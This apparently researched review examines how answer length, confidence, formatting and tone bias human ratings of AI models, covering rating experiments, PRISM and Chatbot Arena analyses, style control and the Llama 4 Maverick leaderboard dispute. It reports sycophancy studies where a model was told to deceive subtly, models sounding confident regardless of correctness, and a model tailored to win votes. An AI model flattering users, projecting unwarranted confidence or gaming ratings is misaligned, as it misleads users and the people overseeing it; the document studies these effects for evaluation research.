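Tone and content are still not fully separated. One question was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer was their velocity. The long, unsure version raised the possibility that the carts were moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A model that has to sound doubtful may invent bad reasons for doubt, and a participant who then trusts the answer less is reacting to its content as well as its tone.

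A confident tone is also a useful cue if it matches how likely the model is to be right. The researchers estimated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and this was a much better guide to correctness, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. They then kept only people's estimates for explanations whose wording happened to match that internal confidence, such as "not sure" when confidence was low. In this subset, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than they did with the models' ordinary explanations. However, the models used a confident tone whether or not they were likely to be right.

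Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to estimate the probability that an answer was correct, so their results show that style can change how accurate people believe an answer is, not only whether they like long answers. However, participants could not look anything up, and most lacked the knowledge to check the academic questions. When they had to choose their own answers to these questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time.

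### Persuasive falsehoods

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether crowd raters would prefer sycophantic replies. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a public test of truthfulness and a podcast that debunks health fads, and the rest from GPT-4. For each one, raters saw a message from a user who held the misconception and two replies, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five raters judged each pair, making 1,330 comparisons in total, and were told not to check facts elsewhere.

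The raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The measure of difficulty was the probability Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true. The easiest group included the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest included the claim that the sun looks yellow from space, which most people have never had reason to question. The raters were judging replies to someone else, although some may have shared the mistaken belief. Sharma and colleagues saw the experiment as a test of how well people can oversee answers outside their expertise.

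The researchers deliberately gave the false replies an advantage. They told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 persuasive replies for each misconception, and used a reward model to pick the best. They describe no such selection for the truthful replies. The experiment therefore shows how raters handle falsehoods designed to be convincing, which is a harder task than most rating work.

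It is also a less direct test of style. The false replies had invented reasons as well as smooth prose, so a rater who chose one may have been persuaded by a bad argument they couldn't check. Sharma and colleagues add that some of the misconceptions they tested may be true. But the decline with difficulty suggests that raters resisted persuasive writing largely because they already knew the answer.

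### Programmers who could run the code

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) had 12 people with programming experience, most of them students, compare answers from ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) with human-written answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In a separate analysis of 517 questions, the researchers had found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and unnecessary text in 77%.

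The 12 participants had 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions and produced 56 pairs of ratings. They could run code and search the web, but could not consult Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the questions. Both answers appeared in the same fonts and layout.

In the final version of the study, participants preferred the human answer 65.2% of the time and rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.41 against 3.21 on a 5-point scale. They overlooked wrong answers 39.3% of the time. When the researchers asked why, seven participants mentioned ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relationship between how familiar people were with a topic and whether they overlooked a wrong answer.

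Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77.3% were wrong. This is less damning than it sounds, because five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong and choosing among them at random would have produced a wrong one about 63% of the time. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference comes to roughly three choices.

Kabir and colleagues also did not vary style on its own. ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in length, politeness and accuracy, and participants could tell which was which about 81% of the time, so their opinion of ChatGPT may have affected their choice. The reasons participants gave are suggestive, but people are often wrong about what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson's students were. The study's most useful result is that participants who had some expertise and could test the answers still missed many errors within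 a 20-minute limit, even though they mostly chose the better answer.

### Formatting and polishing with newer models

Confidence and length seem to influence people more than layout does, at least in one small test. In *Judging the Judges*, two people compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. One person chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, for a combined 57%, and they agreed on barely half of the pairs. Four of the five LLM judges chose markdown at least 73% of the time.

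This is evidence against assuming that people share the biases of LLM judges. If human readers favored headings and bullet points as strongly as most of those models did, 60 verdicts would have been enough to show it. They could still have missed a moderate preference. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could be as high as 70%, equivalent to almost 150 Elo points. One of the two judges was also the study's author, who knew what it was testing. The author excluded the verdicts of a third volunteer, who chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, those choices split 14 for markdown and 16 for prose, which shows that careless ratings can resemble impartial ones.

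*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tested the effect of style in scientific writing while holding the content largely constant. Readers compared passages by human scientists with versions that an LLM had rewritten to improve them. They tended to prefer the rewrites, most strongly for clarity and excitement, though they still preferred a substantial share of the originals. They were divided on trustworthiness, with some clearly favouring the human text and others strongly favouring the LLM's. Polish therefore made the writing seem clearer but not reliably more trustworthy, a weaker halo effect than Nisbett and Wilson found. Many readers also tried to guess which version involved an LLM, using clues such as uniform sentence length and bullet lists. People who have learned to associate a smooth style with chatbots may trust it less.

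*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports a similar experiment with personal advice. An LLM edited comments from the discussion site Reddit and answers by GPT-4o, either by itself or with guidance from experts. Raters thought best of the human comments that the LLM edited by itself, and least of those it edited with expert guidance. Length may explain part of this, because the LLM tended to lengthen the comments when it worked alone and kept them closer to their original length when it had guidance.

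The ranking changed when raters considered which advice would do the most good in the long term. GPT-4o's answers took the top two places, although the expert-guided human comments still came last. The same people reading the same texts can therefore favour a different style of advice depending on what they are asked. No one knows which advice would have helped most, so neither ranking can be treated as the unbiased one.

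### From planted errors to everyday rating

Random assignment supports the conclusion that tone and length caused the changes in these experiments, but it doesn't show how many everyday ratings they distort. That also depends on how often the more polished answer is the worse one, which researchers control in an experiment. Half of Wu and Aji's twelve kinds of answer contained factual errors, and a third had faulty English. Today's leading models all write fluently, so a rater comparing two of them will rarely have to choose between a fluent answer with a factual error and an accurate one in broken English.

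Suppose the more polished answer is the worse one in 5 of every 100 comparisons, and raters prefer it in half of those. Style would then cause two or three wrong ratings per 100. If the more polished answer were worse in 30 of every 100 comparisons, raters who still preferred it half the time would give 15 wrong ratings. The experiments provide rough evidence of how often raters prefer a polished but worse answer, and almost none of how often the more polished answer is worse.

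This weakness may also be different in current rating work. Current models make fewer mistakes than those of 2023, but the remaining ones are probably harder to spot than a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee. Sharma and colleagues' raters did worse as the misconceptions became less obvious, which suggests that subtle errors would get past raters more often. On the other hand, developers now hire people with relevant degrees for specialist questions and let them search the web. Such advantages helped Kabir and colleagues' programmers but did not solve the problem, and Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters missed most factual errors even though they were allowed to look things up.

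Good models also differ less from one another in style than the answers compared in these experiments. A model told to sound "cautious, defensive and uncertain" is far more hesitant than any commercial chatbot, and few products offer a bare verdict with no explanation. Halving the difference in tone might halve its effect on ratings, or remove the effect entirely if raters react only to a tone that stands out. None of these experiments varied confidence in small enough steps to show which is true.

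## What large sets of stored ratings reveal

Stored ratings record how people judged answers with the length, layout and tone that models actually produced, so they avoid the exaggerated contrasts of many experiments. Researchers can measure features of each answer and estimate how ratings vary with each feature. But because nobody assigned the features at random, a feature associated with high ratings may not have caused them.

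### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing several answers that one person rated for the same question is better than comparing all the long answers in a dataset with all the short ones. The second comparison would be misleading because some questions need long answers and some raters give everything high scores.

The PRISM dataset records both what people say they value in AI answers and how they score actual answers. In late 2023, paid online workers living in 35 countries used sliders to show how important various qualities of AI answers were to them. Each participant then held about six conversations, some on a topic of their choice and others about their values or a controversial issue. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100.

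Chen and colleagues reanalysed 29,347 of these answers in 2026, covering 1,396 participants and 21 models. Their equation is, in simplified notation,

score = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂ + m + p + error

Each conversation has its own constant c, which accounts for whatever its answers share, such as a hard question or a generous rater. Each x is a feature of the text and each w is its weight. The term m accounts for the model that wrote the answer, and p for the answer's position on the screen. Without m, if a strong model wrote long answers, the weight on length would include the effect of the model's strength. The features are on a common scale, so each weight is the change in score associated with an increase of one standard deviation in that feature among answers to the same question.

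| Feature | Points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the question | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (no unfinished sentences, repetition or similar defects) | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, but 5.56 points is small compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a conversation. The model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within conversations. Adding all twelve text features raised this to 25.6%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

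In later turns of a conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model. Longer answers still scored higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation, which differences in ability between models cannot explain. This effect is smaller than the 5.56 points, part of which may have come from differences between models that a single adjustment for each model doesn't capture.

The answers were also short by today's standards. Half had 57 words or fewer, and a cap on length cut off 12.9% of them mid-sentence. Lengthening an answer from 30 words to 60 may add a needed explanation, while lengthening one from 600 to 1,200 may only add padding. PRISM can't show whether people would give higher ratings to both kinds of added length.

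Length mattered more for some requests than others. Its weight was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those on topics participants chose themselves, and it rose with the length of the participant's message. Someone who raises a disputed issue or writes a detailed question probably wants a fuller reply, so part of the raters' preference for longer answers looks like good judgment.

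### Confidence, refusals and errors

Raters in other datasets also marked down answers that refused or admitted limits. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, analysed about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, assessed the two answers in each pair on 28 properties, such as friendliness, clarity and freedom from severe errors, and the researchers counted words for a twenty-ninth, length. For each property they recorded +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were equal. They then estimated

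P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉))

where each φ is one of those comparisons and each α is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry curve with properties of the answers in place of the strengths of the models. The weight of a property gives the chance that an answer wins if it is better on that property and equal on the rest, with 50% meaning that the property makes no difference.

For each kind of error, the table shows the average chance that an answer with fewer such errors won, as judged by human voters and by GPT-4-Turbo.

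| Advantage | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

Human voters cared about severe errors but were practically indifferent to milder ones. In small talk and discussions of values, they favoured length more than any other property. When users had expressed an opinion, voters most favoured answers that supported it.

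The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is partly circular, because the same model marked the errors and judged the answers. It would naturally judge an answer less favourably if it had found a mistake in it. Where a voter and GPT-4-Turbo disagreed about the facts, the analysis would make the voter look insensitive to errors. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85.1% of the errors the model had marked, so the circularity is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

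Voters also disliked answers containing admissions of limits, especially when the request was unsafe. This may reflect the lack of help rather than a bias against honesty, since refusals usually don't help the user. In PRISM, participants penalised phrases such as "I cannot provide", but advice to be careful or to consult a professional made almost no difference to their scores.

Confidence appears among the favoured traits in Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*. Their software asks a language model which of two answers shows more of a given trait, then compares its verdicts with people's choices. The result is a "strength" between −1 and 1:

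strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the answers differ in the trait, and agreement is how often people chose the answer with more of it, rescaled so that 50% is 0 and 100% is 1. For example, if one answer sounds more confident in half of the pairs and people choose it in 60% of those, the strength is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. Confidence had this same measured strength in 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from mid-2024. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11, while admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05.

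The software measures formatting much better than factual correctness, so the results don't show that voters cared more about formatting than facts. Two of the researchers checked the software by labelling 101 pairs by hand. When they and the language model both saw a difference in verbosity, they agreed on which answer was wordier 95% of the time. For factual correctness, they agreed only 64% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Errors like these usually weaken the apparent link between a trait and people's choices. The same problem affects any study that counts words exactly but estimates correctness.

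### Looking right and being right

Raters may reward length because they take it as a sign of accuracy. After each conversation, PRISM participants scored their favourite first answer on seven qualities. Chen and colleagues found that the longer this answer was compared with the others, the more "factual and informative" participants considered it and the more viewpoints they thought it covered. The number of figures and names per 100 words, a rough measure of information density, was almost unrelated to perceived factuality. Participants also tended to rate answers with lists and headings as more helpful, and refusals as less helpful.

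All of these links were weak. Answers one standard deviation longer scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher on perceived factuality. That result is also hard to interpret because participants gave a single score for informativeness and factuality, and an answer twice as long can easily be more informative without being more factual. Writing quality, which the survey described as "well-written and coherent", was most closely linked to the absence of defects such as unfinished sentences, so participants seem to have noticed the feature they were judging on this measure.

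In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) tried to separate correctness from the appearance of correctness. They studied rationales, the explanations models give for their conclusions, using 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 from MT-Bench, a standard test. Three language models scored the explanations on 12 attributes, and the researchers scored a sample themselves. They trained a program to predict people's choices from these scores and estimated how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

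Correctness, completeness and plausibility were the strongest predictors overall. The researchers defined plausibility as whether an explanation seems believable "regardless of truth", so its high rank suggests that people vote for explanations that sound right. Grammar did not reach the top five in either dataset, whether a language model or the researchers did the scoring. This may be because most of the explanations were grammatical.

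The results don't show how often people chose a plausible but wrong explanation over a correct one. Correct explanations usually sound plausible too, and a language model that misses a mistake will probably score the explanation highly for both plausibility and correctness. Because the two scores are so often similar, the program can attribute people's choices to either one with little effect on its predictions. Explanations that scored high on one and low on the other would be much more informative.

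### What people say they want

Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average, and that of helpful and relevant answers at 90. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. At first they found almost no connection. Across seven qualities, participants who gave a quality higher priority weighted the matching text feature only 0.09 points more on average, which is indistinguishable from zero.

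That test used crude measures, such as the density of figures and names to represent factuality, although an answer can be full of invented names. So the researchers also measured each model's qualities by other participants' opinions of its answers. People who gave a quality higher priority did favour models that others considered strong on it, with an average effect of 0.85 points. The effect disappeared when the researchers mismatched priorities and qualities, for example by pairing an interest in safety with a model's reputation for creativity. Much of the apparent gap between what people said they valued and what they rewarded may therefore come from poor measures.

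The survey didn't ask about length, so participants who rewarded it were not contradicting their survey answers. In their written comments, software detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. A one-standard-deviation shift towards asking for brevity lowered the weight of length by 0.78 points. By the same estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers in every conversation would barely reward length.

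This suggests that the reward for length partly reflects a preference people know they have. The link also held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, which participants had not written to justify the scores in question. But comments in the same conversation had no detectable link with how much length counted in the scores, which is hard to explain. The software found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader would have identified.

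Participants differed a good deal in how much they favored longer answers. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight of length was 0.23, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would prefer the shorter answer when everything else in the equation is equal. This figure is rough, because a second method with fewer assumptions couldn't establish that people differed consistently.

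Asking people to explain their choices reveals little about which features of the answers influenced them. Participants in PRISM gave a quality much more importance as a reason for their choice when they thought the answer did well on it, but the importance they gave it hardly depended on the answer's length or formatting. Length may still have shaped how factual they thought an answer was, as the lens model suggests.

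### Why the estimates differ

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found much weaker effects in about 169,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that researchers use to train reward models. The preferred answers were only 2.87 words longer on average. Being chosen had a correlation of 0.017 with sentiment and −0.007 with politeness, so neither had a meaningful link with preference on its own.

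Length had a small effect partly because the two answers in most HH-RLHF pairs were about equally long, so it could influence few choices. Comparing averages can also hide a consistent preference. Suppose answers range from 20 to 400 words depending on the question, the two answers in each pair differ by three words, and people always choose the longer one. The average lengths of chosen and rejected answers would still be almost identical.

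Oprea and Bâra caution that features with weak effects on their own may matter in combination. They gave reward models four extra pieces of information: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the question. The best model's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, rose from 0.74 to 0.84 with all four and to 0.77 with length alone. This supports their point, but not for sentiment or politeness, which they did not add. Their refusal measure flagged about 72% of both chosen and rejected answers, so many of those answers probably weren't refusals.

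The main results for length are not on a common scale:

| Study | Ratings | What the analysis held constant | Result for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | PRISM, late 2023 | Question, rater, model, screen position and 11 text features | 5.56 points out of 100 per standard deviation |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | Chatbot Arena votes | Question, voter and 28 other properties | Among the three most favoured properties for advice, conversation and factual questions |
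| Findeis and colleagues | Chatbot Arena, mid-2024 | Question and voter | Strength of 0.16 |
| Findeis and colleagues | MultiPref | Question and rater | Strength of 0.30 to 0.37 |
| Oprea and Bâra | HH-RLHF | Question | Chosen answers 2.87 words longer |

In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers, so their preferences can be compared directly. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert ratings and 0.37 in both sets of non-expert ratings. Experts also rewarded structured formatting slightly less. The overall gap between the two groups was much smaller than the one Wu and Aji found between their experts and crowd raters.

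The gap between experts and non-experts in MultiPref is also much smaller than the gap between MultiPref and Chatbot Arena, which had different questions, models and voters. The strength measure adds to such gaps because it falls when fewer pairs of answers differ in the trait. Refusals scored only −0.05 on Chatbot Arena, for example, but a rare trait can have a low strength even if it usually decides the vote when it appears.

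Topic and setting also affect what raters prefer. Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM participants, like Chatbot Arena voters, favoured verbosity, confidence and factual correctness. But they also preferred more polite and less casual language, perhaps because many of their conversations were about values or controversial issues.

### Longer answers may contain more

None of these estimates shows how much of the reward for length is bias. A longer answer may give another useful example, mention an exception or explain a step that the shorter one skips. If the analysis doesn't measure that content, length gets the credit. Leaving other features aside, the estimated weight of length is

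estimated weight = b + a × d

where b is the number of points raters give for a standard deviation of length itself, a is the number they give for a standard deviation of useful content, and d is how many standard deviations of useful content come with each one of length. Suppose a is 8. If d is 0.5, content accounts for 4 of the 5.56 points in PRISM and length itself for 1.56. If d is 0.7, content accounts for practically all of them. Nobody has measured a or d in PRISM, so the same result is compatible with a sizeable bias or none.

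Controlling for content helps only to the extent that content is measured well. Li, Zhou and colleagues controlled for richness of information, among other properties, and voters asking for advice still favoured longer answers. But their comparison recorded only which answer was richer. An answer with ten extra useful points counted the same as one with a single extra point, so what looked like a preference for length could partly have been a preference for more information.

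A rater may also believe that a long answer is more informative even when it isn't, so controlling for the rater's own opinion of the content would hide part of the bias.

Li, Zhou and colleagues also changed the answers themselves, telling four models to show either the three properties that human voters liked most for each kind of request or the three they liked least. Two of the researchers compared the answers to 80 questions with answers from GPT-4-Turbo. Aiming for the favoured properties raised a model's win rate by at most 3.75 percentage points, or three questions, and two of the models gained nothing. The gains may have been small because the models' answers already had most of what voters liked. Aiming for the least favoured properties cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate from 23.75% to 3.75%. This test can't isolate the effect of style either, because the instructions combined properties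 of style and substance.

In a better test, people who don't know the ratings would first count the correct, relevant points in each answer. If raters reward content, the weight of length should shrink towards zero once the analysis includes that count. Researchers could then write two new versions of each answer, one padded with text that adds no new point and one trimmed without losing any. If padding raises the score, raters are rewarding length itself. Steyvers and colleagues ran a similar test and found that longer explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong answers, but they asked how likely an answer was to be correct, not how good it was overall. PRISM would be a practical place to start because most of its answers are short enough to check point by point.

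## Public voting leaderboards and the attempt to subtract style

Nobody has yet counted the useful points in each PRISM answer, so researchers usually correct for the influence of length statistically. The best-known attempt comes from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was first run by the research collective LMSYS. It got its own site in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), then became a company called LMArena and is now called Arena. By June 2026 its text leaderboard ranked 366 models using 6.8 million votes.

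### Votes without an answer key

Chatbot Arena reveals which models wrote the two answers only after the visitor has voted. Chiang and colleagues valued the constant stream of new requests from real users. But because visitors ask their own questions, nobody can prepare correct answers in advance.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, in more than 100 languages. About a quarter of the recent requests involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. The record of each vote includes the conversation, the winner, the amount of text and formatting, and labels for the type of request, but not whether the winning answer was correct. Checking the answers afterwards would be a huge job.

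LMArena removes some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that limiting very common prompts filtered out about 10% of votes in July 2025. Another filter dropped conversations in which visitors tried to make a model reveal its identity, and a later one excluded people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. These filters protect the ranking from manipulation and careless voting, but they don't remove sincere votes for answers that are confident but wrong.

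A mistake can carry over into the next vote. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation with a new pair of models after voting. Both models receive the previous winning answer as context and have to continue from it, even if it was false. About 70% of the votes in LMArena's data were the first in their conversation.

### How style control works

In August 2024, the operators wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* had examined contests between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini often used lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

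LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to estimate how much of a model's score came from its length and formatting. The method adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry equation:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x_A − x_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

As before, x_A and x_B are the strengths of the models. Each z is the difference between the two answers in length, lists, headers or bold text, and its γ is the weight of that difference in the votes. Length is counted in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes.

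To calculate each z, LMSYS first divides the difference between the answers by their total:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

This makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. LMSYS then puts the four results on a common scale so that their weights are comparable.

A single calculation finds the strengths and weights that best fit all the votes. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the same model writes longer answers to some questions than to others. If models generally do better than usual when their answers are longer than usual for that pairing, length gets a positive weight.

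LMSYS published these weights:

| Features in the calculation | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered about eight times as much as lists, the most influential kind of formatting. Lists seem to matter more when the calculation leaves out length, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer and the effect of their length is counted as an effect of lists.

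A simplified example shows what the correction does to a score. Suppose model A wins 64 of every 100 votes against model B, which gives it a lead of 100 rating points. A's answers have 600 tokens and B's have 300, so the proportional difference is 0.33. Assume that this is one unit on the common scale, and that A is also one unit ahead on each kind of formatting. The style terms then add up to

0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.323

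A 64% share of the votes corresponds to a total of 0.575 in the equation's exponent. Subtracting 0.323 for style leaves 0.252 for the difference in strength, or about 44 rating points. Style control removes 56 of A's 100 points, 43 of them because of length. A would win an estimated 56% of the votes if both models' answers had the same length and formatting.

On the real leaderboard, the correction moved some models much more than others. The table shows their ranks before and after LMSYS controlled for all four features, first on all requests and then on only the harder ones.

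| Model | All requests | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell, and the two Claude models rose. LMSYS also wrote that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed in sixth place overall. Ranks can make the changes look larger than they are. Five models had previously shared sixth place, so a modest change in score could move one of them several places.

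### From an experiment to the default

Style control now appears to be the default for text, though the evidence is indirect. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the operators switched the default for Search Arena, where models answer with the help of web search, to ordinary Bradley-Terry after noticing that style affected votes differently there. This exception makes sense only if other leaderboards used style control by default. Arena has published the history of its text, image-understanding, search and document leaderboards both with and without the correction.

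Search answers also have citations, a kind of polish that the four original features don't measure. A voter can see at once that a sentence has a citation, but has to open the source to find out whether it supports the sentence. If voters reward citations without opening them, a model can gain votes by adding irrelevant ones, and adjusting for word and heading counts would not correct for this.

The operators have tried controlling for other features. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to include the number of emojis and a five-step scale of tone, from very negative to very positive. They planned to offer this for every category, but the data LMArena released later that year listed only length and formatting counts for style control, so the default ranking may still leave out emojis and tone. The style weights in that data were fairly stable over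 time.

Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats on its site into comparisons between two models. In these votes, people tended to favour the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each effect in May. Like style control, the second correction gives a model less credit for winning under favourable conditions.

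### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025, a dispute over a model tailored to voters gave style control an unplanned test. Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download, and advertised an LMArena score of 1417. That score, which ranked second on the leaderboard, belonged to an "experimental chat version" rather than the public model. Testers soon reported that the public model did noticeably worse elsewhere.

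LMArena released the requests, answers and votes from more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Llama 4. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, the model was asked what time it was and gave a list of options in bold type with emojis instead of a simple answer.

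LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

Meta did not deny tailoring the model. AiNews quotes a spokesperson's statement to the news site TechCrunch that it was "a chat optimized version" that also performed well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to new installations of the model that still needed work.

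In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena replied that Meta had misread its policy and should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to update its rules. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules had not forbidden customised versions, and Meta had correctly labelled this one as experimental. However, Meta had not warned that the score did not apply to the public model.

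With style control, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth, still 27 places above the public version. The correction may have missed much of the tailoring, since the 2024 method did not adjust for emojis or tone. The experimental version may also have given better answers. The ranks alone are not enough to tell, and The Decoder notes that score differences between models were often marginal.

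The current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* require a developer whose model appears on the leaderboard before its release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

The rules still allow developers to tailor a model to voters. Developers can test several anonymous variants before release, receive the scores privately and choose which one to launch. Arena also shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models. If the most popular variant leads because of its style, the developer can still release it under the rules.

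### Evidence from other voting sites

In September 2025, the data company Scale AI launched a rival leaderboard that collects votes during everyday use. Its chat service occasionally asks people to compare the model they are using with another. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a strong preference for longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These figures do not adjust for the strength of the models that wrote the answers.

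Scale AI's version of style control adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. It moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

One result in the report is also a good argument for the correction. OpenAI's o3 did not reliably format its answers through the connection Scale AI used, so voters often saw plain text where other models had headings and lists. Controlling for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. A developer who wants to know how well o3 reasons has little reason to count missing formatting against it, especially if their product will format the text.

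Voters on Scale AI's site tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they may have taken a long wait as a sign of careful thought. The operators of *compar:IA*, the French government's voting site, instead expect that faster answers may seem more fluent or reliable. Scale AI shows both answers as the models write them, while *compar:IA* shows them together once both are ready.

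*compar:IA* opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of requests in French. Its operators expect voters to favour answers that are long, confident or filled with emojis, as well as answers that agree with them, and to give too much weight to the beginning of an answer. They also warn that some people may not read both answers. Most of these warnings come from other research, not from measurements of votes on *compar:IA*. They are consistent with the mouse-tracking study in which participants skipped more words as an answer went on.

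The voting situation may also favour answers that make a good first impression. Visitors often ask short questions to test the models and may not need the answers. Comparing two answers side by side makes differences in style obvious but can make it hard to tell whether either one is complete, safe or useful in the long run. The operators cannot reweight the votes to represent the French public because they collect no information about voters' age, education or profession. They describe their leaderboard as exploratory and educational, and publish their data so that others can study the biases.

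### What subtracting style can miss or remove

Style control can remove only the effects of features that someone has measured. The 2024 version has no term for a confident tone, so if confidence wins votes, those votes still count towards the model's strength. It has no term for refusals either, although these may have contributed to Claude's low rank. LMSYS mentions that operators could add words associated with refusal to the calculation, but this correction would treat a serious failure to help the same as the right response to a dangerous request.

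Style control may also subtract real quality that comes with length. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and can also make it more accurate. The correction attributes part of that answer's advantage to length, so the model loses credit for reasoning well.

Scale AI's control for loading time raises the same problem more sharply. Some models can spend extra time "thinking" before they answer, and in Scale AI's data the thinking versions of Claude models beat the ordinary ones on difficult requests. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. This correction is sensible if voters like slow answers only because waiting makes them seem thorough, but if the extra time produced better answers, it removes some of the quality the leaderboard should reward.

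Style control cannot correct for false claims stated confidently. Suppose two answers about pension rules have the same length and formatting, but one confidently gives the wrong contribution limit. Every z in the equation is then zero, so a vote for the wrong answer counts in full.

The correction can even favor a wrong answer. Suppose the accurate answer is longer because it mentions an important exception. The equation predicts that it will probably win because of its length, so it gets less credit if it does. If the short, wrong answer wins, it gets extra credit for overcoming a disadvantage in style. Over many votes this will do little harm if such cases are rare, but the leaderboard doesn't measure how often they occur.

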